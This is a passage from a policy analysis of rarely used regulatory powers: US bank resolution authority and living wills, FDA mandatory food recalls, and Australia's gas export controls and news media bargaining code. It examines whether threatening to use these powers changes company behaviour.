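The episode rules out the explanation that the authority goes unused because too many people have to agree. The systemic risk exception requires almost the same approvals, from two-thirds of each board and the Treasury secretary, and officials obtained them within days.

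Officials guaranteed the uninsured deposits at the two banks but did not protect their shareholders or bondholders. The owners of other regional banks therefore had no reason to expect a rescue, but large depositors did. The Congressional Research Service notes that few people had previously thought either bank too big to fail, and that the guarantee signalled to banks and their uninsured depositors that they could worry less about risk. Large depositors can discipline a bank by withdrawing their money when it looks unsafe, and the guarantee gave them less reason to watch for signs of trouble.

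Congress had tried to prevent such rescues in 2010, when it barred the Federal Reserve from emergency lending to individual firms outside broadly available programmes and limited the systemic risk exception to banks that the FDIC had already taken over. *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion* (Skinner 2025) argues that the agencies' combined response in 2023 still amounted to the kind of sweeping guarantee that lawmakers had meant to rule out. Officials have invoked the systemic risk exception six times, five of them in the 2008–2009 crisis, and have never used the Orderly Liquidation Authority. Creditors would give that record some weight when predicting what officials will do in the next crisis.

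### Credit Suisse

The Swiss case is a better test, because the government had a plan that applied to Credit Suisse. A year before the bank collapsed, Switzerland's financial regulator had approved the bank's emergency plans and called them "effective and ready to implement". The strategy, like the American method, was to impose losses at the parent company and keep the rest of the group running. According to Zhang, a later review by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, found that the authorities could have carried it out.

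The Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. The Swiss National Bank provided $108 billion in cash support, and the government agreed to cover up to $10 billion of losses on Credit Suisse's bad assets. The authorities wiped out $17 billion of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis, but spared shareholders a total loss. They also denied shareholders a vote on the deal and threatened to remove directors who resisted it.

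| Case | Shareholders | Bondholders | Large depositors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly Liquidation Authority, as planned | Lose first | Parent's unsecured creditors lose next | Keep access to their money | FDIC |
| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank | No protection | No protection | Full protection | Congressional Research Service |
| Credit Suisse | Partly rescued | Holders of $17 billion of special bonds lost everything | Stayed with the bank under UBS | Zhang |

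The authorities preferred the merger because it offered immediate certainty. They worried that imposing losses on shareholders and bondholders would spread trouble elsewhere, that customers might not trust a restructured Credit Suisse, and that the procedure might go wrong. Ignatowski and Korte had expected these concerns to deter officials from liquidating a large bank. The decision therefore supports their explanation, although it involved a different country's power and came nine years after their study.

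Other large banks could draw mixed lessons from the takeover. Credit Suisse lost its independence and its managers lost control. But its shareholders did better than they would have under the plan, which the authorities did not use even though the bank had performed poorly for over a decade. The takeover also made the Swiss threat harder to carry out in future, because it left the country with a single giant bank, whose balance sheet was about twice the size of the national economy, and no rival of comparable size to buy it. Zhang sees no chance of restoring the credibility of the Swiss regime.

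### Why officials hesitate

In a panic, officials have to act before they know whether the trouble is limited to one bank or affects the whole system. Silicon Valley Bank's finances were unusual, but rising interest rates had hurt every bank that held long-dated bonds, and within days depositors were leaving other banks too. Wealthy investors were publicly demanding a rescue. Zhang argues that under these conditions officials will choose a method that has worked before over an untried one, since a mistake could cause a recession.

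Some evidence supports their fear. In *Bank Resolution Regimes and Systemic Risk*, Beck, Radev and Schnabel measured how much distress at individual banks in 22 countries added to the risk facing the whole financial system. For banks in countries with more comprehensive powers to wind up failing banks, this risk rose more after bad shocks, such as Lehman's default, and fell more after good news. One possible reason is that investors who believe they could lose money have more reason to pull out in a crisis. If so, the powers made panics worse because investors believed they would be used.

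That study measured how banks responded to shocks, not how much risk they chose to take beforehand, so it does not confirm or refute the 7% effect. A power could make individual banks more careful in normal years and still make a general panic more severe.

Zhang proposes that regulators gain practice by using the authority on companies whose failure would matter without threatening the economy. To allow this, Congress would lower the threshold for the Dodd-Frank regime from $250 billion in assets to, for example, $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 banking groups. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending offers a precedent. In the 2008 crisis, the Fed took nine months to set up six programmes, many of them from scratch. In 2020 it launched thirteen in two months, and the announcement alone calmed some markets.

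Emergency lending is a generous precedent, because borrowers welcome the loans, whereas nobody wants to be liquidated. Zhang also accepts that practice on small firms would prove little. Since 2010, 373 banks with less than $10 billion in assets have failed without special treatment, yet investors still expect the government to rescue large ones. A large firm can infer little about its own chances from a regulator's record with small firms, because closing a large one would do much more harm.

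There are also signs that the FDIC has neglected its preparations for using this power. In September 2023 its inspector general concluded that in more than twelve years the agency had neither focused consistently on developing its liquidation programme nor fully established the programme's key elements, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog finds problems with FDIC large bank alternative liquidation program* (2023). Seven months later, the FDIC published its detailed account of how a liquidation would work.

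### Rejecting a bank's living will

Title I of the same act gave regulators a milder power, and they have used it. Large banking groups must submit "living wills", plans for their own rapid and orderly failure under ordinary bankruptcy law. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can jointly reject a plan as not credible. If the bank fails to correct it, they can impose tougher financial requirements or limit the bank's growth, and after two more years they can make it sell parts of its business. The early steps in this process do little harm to depositors or borrowers.

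In April 2016 the agencies rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JP Morgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. A letter published by the Federal Reserve (2016) warned Wells Fargo that it could face restrictions if its next submission did not fix the problems. All five banks sent revisions in October. In December the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016) reported that all but Wells Fargo had corrected their plans. According to the ABA Banking Journal, regulators were still dissatisfied with Wells Fargo's efforts to simplify its legal structure and with its arrangements for services shared between its businesses.

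The agencies then prohibited Wells Fargo from expanding internationally and from buying companies outside banking, according to American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted*. They gave the bank until the end of March 2017 to submit another revision. They lifted the restrictions on 24 April, just over four months after imposing them, because the bank had fixed the remaining problems, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017).

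The sequence is good evidence that the power changed what the banks did. Regulators named specific faults, four banks corrected them under threat, and the fifth did so after a penalty. The banks might have improved their plans eventually, but they probably wouldn't have fixed those particular faults by those dates. Several of them were among the largest in the country, and even so they responded to a penalty that regulators could impose without endangering the financial system.

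Banks could also meet this demand much more cheaply than a demand to take less risk. Revising a plan and simplifying a corporate structure costs money, but it leaves the profitable parts of the business alone. The FDIC says the process has led the largest groups to simplify their structures and funding and to get better at estimating how much cash they would need in a failure. Zhang doubts that the process restrains them much. Between July 2012 and December 2023 the FDIC collected 914 plans from 163 institutions, and once a bank has written its first few, updating them is fairly easy. Zhang also asks how regulators can credibly reject a bank's plan after they set plans aside in a real crisis.

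In June 2026 the FDIC's new chairman, Travis Hill, said that the agency would scale back its living-will requirements for large banks, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Eyes Resolution Planning, Assessment Changes*. *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that Hill wants to replace the banks' long written plans with rapid access to the operational data that the FDIC would need during a failure. Better data could make a liquidation easier to carry out, and so make the threat of one more credible. But if regulators review fewer plans, they will have fewer occasions to use the one part of the system that has visibly changed what the largest banks do.

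## The power to order food recalls

American food companies recall products hundreds of times a year, and the government almost never orders them to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to be able to ask a company to recall contaminated food, or take the matter to court, but for most foods it could not order a recall itself. The Food Safety Modernization Act gave it that power in January 2011. Unlike winding up a giant bank, recalling food is something companies already do routinely, so it is hard to tell which recalls the power caused.

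### The steps from request to order

Under *Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the U.S. Code, FDA can order a food recall only if it finds a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated, or that its label leaves out a major allergen, and that eating it will cause serious harm or death to people or animals, so a label that understates the calories would not qualify. FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Mandatory Food Recalls* (2018) gives examples of qualifying hazards, such as botulinum toxin, undeclared peanuts, and Salmonella in food that people eat without cooking.

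Once it has made these findings, FDA must offer the company in writing the chance to stop selling the food and recall it voluntarily. If the company does not, FDA may order it to stop distribution at once and to tell its customers to do the same. The company can have an informal hearing within two days of that order. FDA must offer the hearing before it may order a recall, set a timetable and demand progress reports. The commissioner, who heads the agency, must personally make the decision to order a recall.

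A company that defies a recall order risks civil fines (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2015), and FDA can also charge it fees. FDA has other enforcement tools, including seizing the company's goods and seeking an injunction. The Congressional Research Service's *Food Recalls and Other FDA Administrative Enforcement Actions* also lists suspending a food facility's registration, which every facility must have.

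### Kasel, USPlabs and Triangle

FDA first used the power against Kasel Associates, a Denver pet treat maker. In 2012, federal and state inspectors found Salmonella in every finished treat they tested and in 48 of 87 samples from the factory. Kasel recalled several lots but refused to recall everything it had made there between April and September. On 13 February 2013, FDA sent the formal notice and gave Kasel two business days to reply. Kasel announced the full recall on 19 February, according to FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2013).

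In Food Safety News' *FDA Flexes Muscles To Achieve Kasel Pet Treat Recall* (2013), an FDA spokesperson credited the threat of a mandatory recall with getting Kasel to comply. The agency had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim. Kasel had refused this particular demand for months and gave in within a week of the notice. FDA had also decided that a seizure or injunction was unnecessary because Kasel had begun to clean up its factory, so without the new power, the remaining treats might well have stayed on sale.

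The second notice went to USPlabs, a Dallas company. Investigators had linked its OxyElite Pro supplements to an outbreak of hepatitis. Of 97 people with the illness, 72 reported taking an OxyElite Pro product. At least three received liver transplants and one died. FDA sent the company a warning letter on 11 October 2013, saying that two of its supplements were adulterated and that it risked enforcement if it kept distributing them. The formal recall notice followed on 6 November, and USPlabs recalled the products three days later, according to FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015).

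The company's response is harder to attribute to the threat in this case, because the November letter also contained new medical evidence. Of 46 patients whose records FDA had reviewed, 27 had taken OxyElite Pro, and 17 of those had taken no other supplement. A company that received such a letter had reason to fear lawsuits and prosecution whether or not FDA could order a recall.

In the third case, the notice did not lead to a voluntary recall. Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company, sold capsules of kratom, a plant-based supplement, and several of its products tested positive for Salmonella. It did not respond to FDA's request for a voluntary recall (Kaur and Ellison, *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*, 2018). On 3 April 2018 FDA issued its first mandatory recall order for food, which required Triangle to recall every food product it had made or handled that contained powdered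 kratom. Triangle had registered to do business in Nevada less than a year earlier (HBW Insight, *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority*, 2018), so it may have had little reputation to protect.

### Three notices in a decade

Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021) counted three uses of the authority in the law's first ten years, and only the Triangle case ended in an order. Food Safety Tech's *No FDA Mandatory Recall Activity in 2015* quotes the agency's report that it did not use the authority that year. FDA's *Fiscal Year 2016 Annual Report to Congress* also recorded no uses, as did its reports for 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024.

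Voluntary recalls are far more common. Companies reported 1,557 food recalls to FDA between October 2012 and early May 2015, or about 600 a year. FDA sent two formal notices in that period.

Some politicians think FDA is too timid. Rosa DeLauro, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has repeatedly called for it to order more recalls. FDA says recalls are "best achieved through voluntary actions by a firm", because manufacturers know their own products and can act faster. The small number of recalls FDA has ordered is consistent with both positions, as it would be for any rarely used power.

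### Would companies have recalled the food anyway?

Most companies would probably have recalled contaminated food even without the new law. Between 2004 and 2008, before it passed, American companies carried out an average of 304 food recalls a year. A company that knowingly leaves contaminated food on sale risks lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of its supermarket contracts, and its managers can go to prison.

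Recalls became more frequent, averaging 676 a year from 2009 to 2013, according to Food Safety News' *Better tests, stronger laws, more foods add up to more recalls* (2018), which took the figures from a Department of Agriculture study. But that period includes two years before the law, and the figures include meat and poultry, which the department regulates and the new power does not cover. The study, as Penn State Food Safety (2018) quotes it, lists several possible causes of the increase, including better detection of hazards, a more complex food supply, closer oversight and two new laws.

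The study also contains some evidence that the recall power was not the main cause of the increase. FDA sorts recalls into three classes by the severity of the hazard, and it can order a recall only for the kind of hazard found in Class I, the most serious. If fear of an order had driven the increase, Class I recalls should have risen while the milder classes stayed roughly flat. But in *Trends in Food Recalls*, Page found increases in all three classes.

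Medical devices offer a longer record. FDA has been able to order device recalls since 1990 and has done so four times, according to 24x7's account of a study by Congress's auditors. The auditors examined 3,934 device recalls, none of them mandatory, and found that manufacturers had identified the problem in 96% of them. When the manufacturer identifies the problem first, FDA has usually had no reason to threaten it. The manufacturer may still fear the consequences of keeping quiet, but those include prosecution and other enforcement, not just a recall order.

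The power should therefore matter most for the few companies that resist recalls. The useful measure of its effect is how quickly those companies recall food once FDA knows about a hazard.

### The Inspector General's review of slow recalls

*The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (2017), by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, FDA's parent department, examined 30 of the 1,557 recalls. The office chose cases with warning signs, such as a slow start or heavy FDA involvement, so the results don't describe recalls in general. Companies began these recalls a median of 29 days and an average of 57 days after FDA learned of the possible hazard.

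| Company | Product | Hazard | Days from FDA's learning of the hazard to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrex Research | Dietary supplements | Unapproved new ingredient | 303 |
| nSpired Natural Foods | Nut butters | Salmonella | 165 |
| Hazelnut Growers of Oregon | Hazelnuts | Salmonella | 151 |
| Oasis Brands | Cheese | Listeria | 81 |
| Blue Bell Creameries | Ice cream | Listeria | 66 |
| USPlabs | Dietary supplements | Unapproved new ingredient | 46 |
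| Mkg Provisions | Smoked salmon | Listeria | 4 |
| Whole Foods Market | Cheese | Listeria | 1 |

All of these were Class I recalls, and every company faced the same law, so the existence of the power can't explain why one company took a day and another took ten months. The Inspector General found that speed depended mainly on how willing the company was to act. Nutrex disputed that its product was unlawful and gave away free samples for more than eight months after FDA's warning letter. The owner of Oasis promised to suspend distribution, then shipped cheese despite knowing it had tested positive for Listeria. At least nine people fell ill in that outbreak, including an infant who died. The owner later went to prison for 15 months.

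In the whole sample, seven companies with Class I hazards took more than 80 days to recall their products, and FDA did not send a formal notice to any of them. A company that stalled in those years could reasonably expect FDA to take a long time to invoke its power.

FDA was often not ready to use its power to order recalls. Its procedures required a committee of scientists to complete a written evaluation of the hazard before the agency could send a notice. In 14 of the 30 cases, FDA could not reuse an earlier evaluation, and in 12 of those it had not finished a new one by the time the company began its recall. In those 12 cases, FDA completed the evaluation a median of 111 days after learning of the hazard. Companies could delay the evaluation by withholding information, and FDA officials told the auditors that they needed stronger evidence when a company was reluctant to recall.

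Staff also disagreed about how much evidence the law required. The statutory standard is only a "reasonable probability" of serious harm, but some thought they needed "water tight" proof. The interim procedures FDA had used since December 2012 did not list the factors staff should weigh.

The nut butter case still shows how a threat might work. FDA found Salmonella in nSpired's factory on 7 March 2014, and by 12 May genetic sequencing had matched it to samples from sick people. On 15 August officials considered using the recall power, and the company agreed to a voluntary recall. Under its own procedures, FDA could not have sent a notice until it completed its hazard evaluation, about two months later. So if the company agreed because it feared an order, it did so before FDA was ready to issue one. But the Inspector General does not say whether anyone had told the company what officials were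 considering.

FDA agreed that it needed to get recalls started faster, but it called the 30 cases "extreme outliers". By its own figures, companies began recalls an average of less than four days after FDA learned of a problem, and less than three days in the most dangerous cases. The Inspector General doubted these numbers. FDA's database had the wrong start date for 11 of the 30 recalls and did not record when the agency first learned of a hazard. The average delay for the 30 recalls was 33 days according to the database, but 57 days according to the paper files.

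The same gap in the data makes it hard to compare recall speed before and after 2011. Someone would have to reconstruct the dates from individual files, as the auditors did. Meat and poultry would make a useful comparison group, because their producers faced many of the same changes in testing and publicity but were not subject to the new FDA power. The existing evidence suggests that the power very probably made Kasel recall more than it would have otherwise and may have hurried USPlabs, but did not stop other companies from delaying for months.

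### What a formal notice adds

USPlabs began its recall 46 days after FDA learned of the hazard, but only three days after FDA sent written notice. Kasel resisted a recall for months, then gave in six days after its notice. The power seems to have had little effect on these companies until FDA threatened in writing to use it.

One reason is that a notice resolves much of a company's uncertainty. Beforehand, the company does not know whether FDA has enough evidence or is willing to act on it. In the notice, FDA states that the trigger is met and can set a deadline. The company should then consider an order much more likely, even though FDA has not ordered anything and the company can still call its recall voluntary.

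FDA would also find it hard to bluff with a notice, because by law it must tell Congress each year how many companies received one and how many failed to comply. Informal pressure leaves no such record. Of the three companies that received notices, only Triangle ignored its notice, and FDA responded with an order. The notices may also reach a wider audience. After the Kasel case, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) told its readers that the agency seemed "ready and willing" to use its new authority.

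The narrow trigger makes these threats more credible, because a laboratory test can often show whether the food is contaminated. The public also loses little when one brand of pet treats is recalled. Officials considering the AI shutdown orders proposed in 2026 would rarely have evidence as clear as a positive Salmonella test, and withdrawing a widely used model would disrupt far more people.

Frequent contact also helps. FDA's district offices handle recalls all the time, so staff and companies both know the routine, and a company that resists will have to deal with the same officials next time. The agency has also prepared for the rarer steps. In April 2016 it set up a team of senior leaders to decide the hardest cases, and its recall manual now includes templates for the notice, the order to stop distribution and the hearing. The FDIC was much slower to prepare to use its liquidation power.

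But a voluntary recall gives FDA less control than an order would. FDA can only ask for the regular progress reports that it could demand under an order. In 11 of the 30 cases the Inspector General reviewed, FDA either did not request reports or did not get any. After USPlabs agreed to its recall, FDA planned to check whether 160 of the company's 1,598 American customers had acted on it, but assigned staff to check only 16. In another recall, of a supplement with an undeclared allergen, inspectors found the product still on sale in three shops ten months later.

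## Australia's unused powers over gas exporters and digital platforms

Australian governments have held unused powers over whole industries, while FDA aims its recall power at one company and one product at a time. The governments invited companies to sign agreements that would make the powers unnecessary, starting with gas exporters in 2017 and adding digital platforms in 2021. The exporters signed a series of agreements, and no minister has ever restricted their exports. Google and Facebook signed deals with news publishers, but in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, decided not to renew its deals, and the government did not invoke its power. In 2026 Parliament passed laws that put standing obligations on both industries.

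### The power to restrict gas exports

Eastern Australia mostly used its own gas until 2015, when plants in Queensland began exporting it as liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Domestic buyers then had to compete with buyers in Asia. By 2017, factories that had paid A$3 to A$4 a gigajoule under old contracts were being quoted around three times that price. That March, the energy market operator forecast shortages from 2019.

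The government responded with the Australian Domestic Gas Security Mechanism, which took effect in July 2017. It allows the resources minister to restrict LNG exports if the country is likely to run short of gas. The power is set out in customs regulations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Domestic Gas Security Mechanism*, so the minister can use it without a new law.

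The Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Review of the Australian Domestic Gas Security Mechanism* (2020) describes the original procedure. The minister first gave formal notice and collected information from producers, large users and regulators. If the minister then expected a shortage in the next calendar year, the next step was to work out how much gas exporters were taking from the domestic market and divide that amount among them. An exporter that supplied more gas to the domestic market than it took out would face no restriction.

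The government called the mechanism a last resort and repeatedly said it would prefer the industry to solve the problem. The forecasts soon got worse, and in September 2017 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, predicted a 2018 supply shortfall of 55 petajoules, about 8% of domestic demand. In October the exporters signed a Heads of Agreement, a non-binding statement of terms. They promised that in a shortage they would offer their uncontracted gas (gas not already sold under long-term contracts) to Australian buyers before selling it abroad.

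They signed a second agreement in 2018. A third, in January 2021, extended the promise to periods without a shortage, and a fourth, in late 2022, added a promise that Australians would pay no more than overseas customers.

### Did the threat bring more gas?

The exporters supplied more gas to the domestic market after 2017. From January 2018 they supplied an average of 8.5 petajoules a month more than they bought from it. Gas in the main pipeline between Queensland and the southern states flowed north, towards the export plants, more than 80% of the time in 2016–17 but less than 40% of the time in 2018–19.

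The energy regulator attributed part of the improvement to "the Government's threat to activate the ADGSM" (the Australian Domestic Gas Security Mechanism). Some companies told the department's review that the mechanism could not have had any effect because nobody had triggered it, but that alone doesn't show it had no effect.

A better objection is that the export plants were still starting up in 2016 and 2017. Their new gas fields produced less than expected, but their contracts obliged them to test the plants, so they bought gas from the domestic market. Once production caught up, they would have needed to buy less under any law. When the market operator withdrew its forecast of a shortage in 2019, it cited the mechanism, but also a lower estimate of export demand, the opening of a new pipeline, and power stations switching away from gas.

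The figures for 2018 are the most persuasive evidence that the threat worked. Asian spot prices were relatively high that year, so the exporters had good reason to send spare gas abroad, yet their contribution to the domestic market grew. Their behaviour in 2019 is much weaker evidence, because Asian prices had fallen to historic lows and selling at home cost them little.

The department's review also found that the power might not have recovered enough gas to cover a real shortage. The rule applied only to exporters that took more gas than they supplied, and by then the exporters were, as a group, net suppliers. The companies may therefore have feared something other than the restriction, such as the national reservation scheme that the government said in August 2019 it was considering. That scheme would permanently oblige producers to keep some gas in Australia.

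### The shortage forecast for 2023

In 2022 the ACCC forecast a gas shortfall of 56 petajoules for 2023. The government's *Strengthening the ADGSM* (2022) called this the largest near-term shortfall ever forecast in Australia. The short notice exposed a weakness in the mechanism, which the government's *ADGSM Issues Paper* (2022) described as complex and slow to produce results.

Ministers renegotiated the Heads of Agreement and did not restrict exports. The federal energy and industry departments' *Gas Market Review Consultation Paper* (DCCEEW and DISR, 2025) credits the agreement with securing an additional 157 petajoules of gas, nearly three times the forecast gap. No shortage occurred. But the 157 petajoules included gas that producers sold through their existing marketing, some of which they would presumably have sold anyway. The paper's figures show that Australians bought much less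 than 157 petajoules of the gas that exporters formally offered under the agreement.

| Period | Offered to Australian buyers (petajoules) | Sold (petajoules) | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to February 2023 | 274 | 7 | 3% |
| February to August 2023 | 26 | 18 | 69% |
| August 2023 to January 2024 | 147 | 41 | 28% |
| January to June 2024 | 49 | 22 | 45% |

The exporters also sell gas at home outside the agreement, so the table understates their total supply. It does show how little they gave up by making the promise. They had agreed only to offer gas, and they generally offered it at about the price they could get overseas. According to the ACCC's *Interim update on east coast gas market* (2025), their offers over the previous year had been A$1 to A$6 a gigajoule above domestic prices. An exporter could keep its promise by making an offer that few Australians would accept,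 then ship the gas to Asia. The ACCC found that all the exporters had honoured the agreement.

### What the exporters wrote about the threat

In 2023 the government redesigned the mechanism to make it faster. The minister now considers each quarter instead of a whole year. The three east coast exporters also share responsibility for any shortfall equally, regardless of how much each has supplied to the domestic market before.

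Two years later the ACCC used its legal powers to obtain internal documents from gas producers. Such documents are rare evidence of whether managers take an unused power seriously. One exporter's document listed "Activation of Export Controls" among the threats to the company. Another named finding "structural solutions to mitigate ADGSM shortfall risk" as a priority. The ACCC concluded that exporters still saw the mechanism as a material risk after eight years without use.

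But exporters that took the threat seriously did not always supply more gas. One told the ACCC that it kept offering gas to Australians to help keep the government from activating its powers. Another said that its board considered the risk of export restrictions each year when deciding how much uncontracted gas to produce, and that its investors saw little attraction in producing more.

The redesign explains the second response. Suppose the country is 30 petajoules short of gas. Under the old rule, an exporter that had supplied more gas to the domestic market than it took out would owe nothing. Under the new rule, it would owe 10 petajoules, the same as an exporter that had taken out more than it supplied. Supplying more gas in advance no longer protects an exporter, and any extra gas it has produced for export might have to stay in Australia.

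Companies have an interest in telling a regulator that regulation discourages investment, so these statements deserve less trust than the internal documents. But they are consistent with the overall figures. Producers' domestic supply fell by around 100 petajoules between 2022 and 2024, while LNG exports rose. Besides the redesign, possible causes include the decline of old southern fields and some producers' decision to pause investment when the government imposed a temporary price cap in December 2022. Still, the ACCC thought the redesign had probably made shortages more likely.

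The quarterly assessments gave the government more chances to bargain. In 2025 the ACCC forecast that one quarter could end anywhere from 9 petajoules short to 6 petajoules in surplus, depending on how much uncontracted gas exporters sold abroad. The exporters committed at least 9 petajoules of additional gas, enough to cover the worst case, and the minister declared that no shortage was likely (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

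The government came closer to invoking the power in April 2026, when the minister gave formal notice that the third quarter might be a shortfall quarter. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Gas supply and demand outlook 2026 quarter 3* (2026) put the possible gap at 12 petajoules and warned that war in the Middle East could make it worse. After a consultation, the minister decided against export controls because storage was nearly full, the pipelines had enough capacity and forecasters expected a warm winter (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). Those reasons would have justified the decision even if the exporters had conceded nothing, so the episode is weaker evidence that the threat influenced exporters than the 9 petajoules promised the year before.

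### From a threat to a reservation

In *Gas Market Review*, a submission from the Grattan Institute think tank, Reeve, Wood and Jefferson (2025) say the threat has helped avert shortages since 2017. But they want to replace it with a continuous duty to supply Australians, written into export licences. They think constant intervention has made the market unpredictable, pushing buyers and sellers towards shorter contracts. The volume sold under contracts of less than a year rose from 28 petajoules in 2021 to 79 in 2024.

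The Australian Workers' Union, many of whose members work in factories that burn gas, was harsher. It dismissed a decade of policy as "half- and non-measures" that had entrenched the problem or made it worse, and called for a gas reservation (AWU, 2025).

The mechanism was meant to prevent shortages, and the government said from the beginning that it was not a price control. The high prices that critics can point to therefore don't show that exporters ignored the threat, though it left many buyers' main complaint unresolved. Before exports began, eastern Australians paid less than A$4 a gigajoule. Prices fell after the mechanism arrived, from peak offers above A$20 in early 2017 to mostly below A$10 from producers in early 2019, but they passed A$30 in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Producers' average price for gas to be delivered in 2026 was A$13.12.

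The government's own review reached a similar view in December 2025. It found that the unused mechanism had influenced exporters, but that neither the mechanism nor the agreements could guarantee supply, according to a summary by Warner, Ooi and colleagues (2025), *Gas Market Review 2025*. The review recommended scrapping both and reserving gas for Australians, so that exporters would have to supply gas rather than just offer it. Ministers suggested reserving 15% to 25%.

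The exporters had accepted a threat they could manage cheaply, but the industry fought for a milder version of the permanent duty. In September 2026 the government changed a fixed 20% reservation to "up to" 20% and delayed its start from July 2027 to January 2028, according to Xinhua's *Australian gov't softens, delays proposal for domestic gas reserve* (2026). In October, after industry lobbying, it agreed to limit the minister's power to vary each exporter's share, according to The Queenslander's *Gas lobby gets its wish as Labor changes reserve scheme* (2026). Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, said in The Point's *Labor’s watered-down gas reservation plan ‘kicks it into the long grass’* that the scheme "probably won't" lower prices.

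Parliament passed the gas reservation scheme on 27 November. The scheme exempts Western Australia, which accounts for about two-thirds of the country's LNG exports and already reserves 15% of its gas, according to The Straits Times' *Australian Parliament passes government plan to reserve 20% of LNG* (2026). Exporters will need licences from January 2027, a year before the duty to supply begins, according to Enerdata's *Australia greenlights a domestic gas reservation scheme* (2026).

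### Designating a digital platform

The government took a similar approach to Google and Facebook. Publishers complained that the two companies profited from news without paying for it and were too powerful to bargain with. In February 2021 Parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code, which puts no duty on any platform until the treasurer "designates" it. A designated platform must bargain with Australian news businesses over payment. If they can't agree, each side submits a final offer and an arbitration panel picks one of the two.

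The panel must choose one of the two sides' offers, which makes the process risky for a platform. If a publisher asks for A$60 million and the platform offers A$10 million, a panel that thinks A$40 million is fair will probably choose the publisher's figure. A platform could avoid this risk by signing enough voluntary deals that the treasurer saw no need to designate it.

Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, but in the weeks before the vote it began signing deals with large publishers. Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February, a week before the law passed, by stopping Australians from seeing or sharing news. It also blocked the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities during the pandemic.

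Facebook agreed to restore news five days later, after the government promised amendments. Under these, the treasurer would have to consider whether a platform had already contributed significantly to Australian journalism through its own deals, and give the platform a month's notice before designating it. The two sides would have to try mediation before arbitration.

These changes made the power easier to avoid. Facebook could now cite deals with some publishers as an argument against designation, even if it refused to deal with others. The month's notice also gave it time to remove news again before any duty to pay began. The government had already made concessions to bring news back after Facebook first removed it.

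Although the government designated no platform under the code, the threat of designation still led Google and Facebook to sign more than thirty deals with Australian publishers, most of them within months of the law. The terms are confidential, but Bucy (2026) puts their value at A$200 million to A$250 million a year. The two companies had paid Australian publishers nothing like that before, and the code is the only obvious explanation for the change.

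Facebook refused to make deals with SBS, a public broadcaster, or The Conversation, a website for articles by academics, although Google signed with both. The treasurer knew about the refusals and did not designate Facebook. Other companies could have taken this as a sign of weakness, though the amendments required the treasurer to consider the deals Facebook did make.

On 1 March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers. It explained that "people don't come to Facebook for news and political content" (The Daily Aus, *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*, 2026). News stayed on Facebook, but Meta would no longer pay for it. The treasurer could have designated Meta in response but did not.

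### Had the threat decayed, or was news worth little to Meta?

Meta's decision suggests that it stopped believing the government would ever use this power. Meta may instead have believed the threat but not minded losing news. A platform can escape the code by removing news, so the most it can lose is what news is worth to it.

Suppose paying publishers costs a platform A$50 million a year and dropping news would cost it A$20 million in lost advertising. The platform will refuse to pay even if it is certain that the treasurer will designate it, because dropping news costs less. The government's credibility matters only if dropping news would cost more than paying. If dropping news would cost A$200 million, and designation would cost at least as much, the platform will pay as long as it thinks the chance of designation is 25% or more.

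Meta's statement that its users didn't want news is weak evidence for this explanation, since any buyer has a reason to play down the value of what it is buying. Meta's conduct in Canada is much stronger evidence. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Meta blocked news there, and The Daily Aus reports that Canadians still could not see news companies on Instagram in 2026. If Meta had been bluffing to get a better price, it would probably have given in by then.

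Google's behaviour supports the same conclusion. It faced the same code and government, which had designated nobody in three years, yet it renewed many of its Australian deals. If companies had generally concluded that designation would never happen, Google could have stopped paying too. Losing news would make Google's search engine worse, whereas people mostly use Facebook and Instagram for other things. Google may also have been trying to prevent a harsher law, so the comparison is not conclusive.

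But news can't have been worthless to Meta in 2021, when it signed deals to keep it. By 2024, Meta had been showing its users less news, and it had learned from its news block in Canada how much it would lose by dropping news. It may also have decided that the Australian government was unlikely to act. Public evidence doesn't show which of these explains the change, and Meta's internal documents, unlike the gas exporters', have not become public.

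The two explanations are connected. If Meta responded to designation by removing news, publishers would get no money and Australians would lose news on Facebook. A sensible treasurer who expected this would hold back, and Meta could predict that. Because Meta could remove news with little loss, designation threatened it less and the government was less likely to act. Prime Minister Albanese and ministers Wells and Mulino later described much the same problem in *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open*, saying that the code let platforms avoid their obligations "by removing news from their service".

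This differs from the loss of credibility that comes from not responding to breaches, because even a treasurer whose toughness nobody doubted would have struggled to make Meta pay.

### A charge that platforms cannot avoid by dropping news

In December 2024 the government announced a replacement threat, the News Bargaining Incentive. It is a charge on large search and social media companies that applies whether or not they carry news. A company can reduce the charge by making deals with publishers.

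The draft law of April 2026 set the charge at 2.25% of a platform's Australian revenue. To encourage deals, it let a platform deduct from the charge 150% of what it paid larger news businesses and 170% of what it paid smaller ones, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026). A platform with A$1 billion in Australian revenue would owe A$22.5 million, or could eliminate the charge by paying larger news businesses A$15 million. Making the deals would therefore save it A$7.5 million, while blocking news would no longer save it anything.

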